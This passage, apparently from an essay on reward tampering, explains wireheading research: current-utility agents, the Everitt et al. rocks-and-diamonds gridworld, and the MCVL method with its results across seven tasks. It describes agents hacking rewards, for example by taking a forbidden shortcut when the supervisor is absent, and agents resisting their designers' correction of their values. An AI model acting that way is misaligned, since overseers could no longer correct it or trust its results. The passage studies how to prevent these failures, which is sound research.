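Here P(s|a) is the predicted probability that action a leads to state s, and P(r|s) is the probability that the sensor then reports reward r. The *utility* u(s) is how good the agent considers the state itself. The sensor's reading doesn't appear in the second formula, so an agent that uses it gains nothing by changing the sensor. But someone has to specify u, which is hard for a goal such as making people happy.

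Everitt and Hutter propose that the agent should learn u from its rewards but take an action only if the reward it expects the sensor to report matches the reward it would expect from its beliefs about what is valuable. In the maze, the agent is certain that the sensor will report 10 at C. If it believes there is only a 1% chance that a room without food is worth 10, the two predictions don't match and it is not allowed to enter. Everitt and Hutter proved that this rule removes the incentive to wirehead, but left open how to construct suitable beliefs reliably.

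### Judging the future by present values

*Current-utility optimisation* means judging every possible future by the agent's current values, even if its values would be different by then. The idea appeared in Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial by its current standards. In 2011, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied similar agents that could modify themselves. Bill Hibbard proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent of this kind won't choose to modify its utility function.

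*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three kinds of agent that can change their own values. A *hedonistic* agent judges each future by the values it will have then, so its best plan is to give itself values that rate everything at the maximum. If that maximum is 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, this plan is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

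An *ignorant* agent uses its present values but doesn't foresee that changing itself would change its later actions. It is therefore indifferent to such changes and might damage itself by accident. A *realistic* agent also uses its present values but does foresee this effect. Hibbard showed that at least one of a realistic agent's best policies leaves its values unchanged, and Everitt and colleagues later proved that all of its best policies make only harmless changes.

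This protection has drawbacks. A realistic agent will resist its designers if they try to correct its values. It may also remove its own tendency to explore, because exploration usually gives worse results in the short term. The proof covers changes to the agent's values but not to its sensors, so an agent that values high sensor readings could still wirehead.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) worked out the best policy for different agents in a small grid. The designers want the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks instead. The agent can correct the mistake by visiting the user, and it can also stand on switches that change the reward for each object.

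| How the agent judges its plans | What its best policy does |
|---|---|
| By whatever reward it will receive | Uses the switches so that rocks and diamonds both pay, then collects both |
| By its current reward function, foreseeing that a change would alter its later choices | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
| By its current reward function, ignoring how a change would alter its later choices | Neither avoids the user nor uses the switches, and collects diamonds |

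Like the agent that avoids blueberries, the agent that collects rocks protects its present goal, but in its case that goal is the wrong one. The agent that ignores future changes to its reward function does what the designers intended because it has no reason to avoid correction. It also has no reason to protect a correct reward function, so neither design is always safer. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore such changes, while some versions of Sarsa may take them into account.

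### Checking an experience before learning from it

These results describe ideal agents that already know what their actions would do to them. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, applied the idea to neural networks. Their method, MCVL, treats each new step of experience as a possible change to the agent's values and checks it before adding it to the replay memory:

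1. Compare the reward the agent received with the one its reward predictor expected. If they are close, accept the step without further checks.
2. Otherwise, make two copies of the agent. Train one on the existing memory and the other on the same memory plus the new step.
3. Run both resulting policies in a simulation. Score them with the agent's present reward predictor, using its present critic for rewards beyond the end of the simulation.
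4. Accept the new step if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well. Otherwise, discard the step and start a new episode.

Suppose an agent in the toy maze wanders into C and its sensor reads 10, but its reward predictor predicted 0. The copy that doesn't learn from this step continues to A, with a score of 3.6. The copy that learns from it goes to C, where the current reward predictor still predicts 0. This second copy scores lower, so the agent discards the step.

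The agent first needs some experience without reward hacking, or it can't tell which rewards are genuine. In four small grids, the researchers first trained the agent on a version without the loophole. In three simulated movement tasks, they collected this experience from random movements, which were unlikely to trigger the false reward. They compared MCVL with ordinary learning and with an *oracle*, an agent trained on the intended reward. They also tried freezing the reward predictor after the initial training and having the agent learn from its predictions without checking new steps.

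| Task | Source of unintended reward | Did the frozen predictor match the oracle without the check? |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | A cell pays +5, but exploiting it moves the box the wrong way | Yes |
| Absent Supervisor | A forbidden shortcut costs nothing when the supervisor is away | No; performance collapsed |
| Tomato Watering | Stepping on a bucket makes every tomato look watered | No, though the comparison wasn't fair |
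| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch makes rocks pay +10 | Yes |
| Reacher, a robot arm | Holding the tip in one small area pays +50 | Yes |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | Hitting the ground hard at speed pays a bonus | Yes on average; one run collapsed |
| HalfCheetah, a running robot | Running fast with a low front end pays a bonus | Yes |

Ordinary learners exploited the unintended rewards, while MCVL performed about as well as the oracle in all seven tasks. The frozen predictor also roughly matched the oracle in five of them, so in most of these tasks a reward predictor trained on clean data was enough. The best evidence for the check comes from Absent Supervisor, where 9 of 10 runs with the frozen predictor did worse than the oracle's worst run. In Tomato Watering, MCVL worked only because the researchers gave it a simulation that tracked which tomatoes were really wet. The frozen-predictor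 agent didn't have this simulation.

MCVL doesn't reject a reward just because it is surprising. In a version of Box Moving where the +5 reward didn't interfere with the task, MCVL accepted every step and learned the best policy. In the standard version, an agent that discarded all surprising rewards couldn't reach the best performance, because some of those rewards contained useful information.

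The check has to cover enough future training. Comparing the policy before and after a single update didn't reliably prevent hacking, because one update rarely changes what the agent does. By the time its behaviour changes, its critic and reward predictor already favour the hack. Most of the grid experiments therefore used 5,000 or more updates for each copy. In Absent Supervisor, one check took as many updates as the agent's entire later training phase, which lasted only 10,000 steps. The movement tasks used few enough checks to be practical, but training still took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual.

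Opryshko and colleagues also proved that if the agent's scores are always within 1 of the intended values, it will reject any step that would reduce its intended performance by more than 2. Keeping the scores that accurate is hard. Without clean initial data, MCVL did no better than ordinary learning in Box Moving. It also became less reliable in Absent Supervisor when the researchers showed ten supervisors instead of one, although this changed only how the grid looked. If the reward predictor has already learned to assign high reward to a loophole, the check won't stop the agent from exploiting it.

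These experiments support two claims from the debate about reward. The ordinary learners came to pursue unintended rewards after encountering them, much as a robot that pressed its button by accident would under the 2022 argument. In Reacher, for example, an ordinary learner found the +50 when a target happened to lie in the right area. MCVL's results also show that an agent can preserve a goal by using its present values to judge possible changes, at least when those values are accurate and it can predict the results of its actions well. All but one of the reported tests based those predictions on the environment's true rules or a specially corrected version of them. The other test, in Box Moving, used a learned model, which worked just as well.

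The researchers programmed the check, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether an agent would learn to protect its values by itself. The experiments also didn't test whether an agent would seek or avoid a reward it had only predicted. MCVL doesn't change how the agent explores, so the agent can still enter C and receive the false reward. It decides only afterwards whether to learn from the experience. In contrast, the agent that liked raspberries never ate a blueberry.
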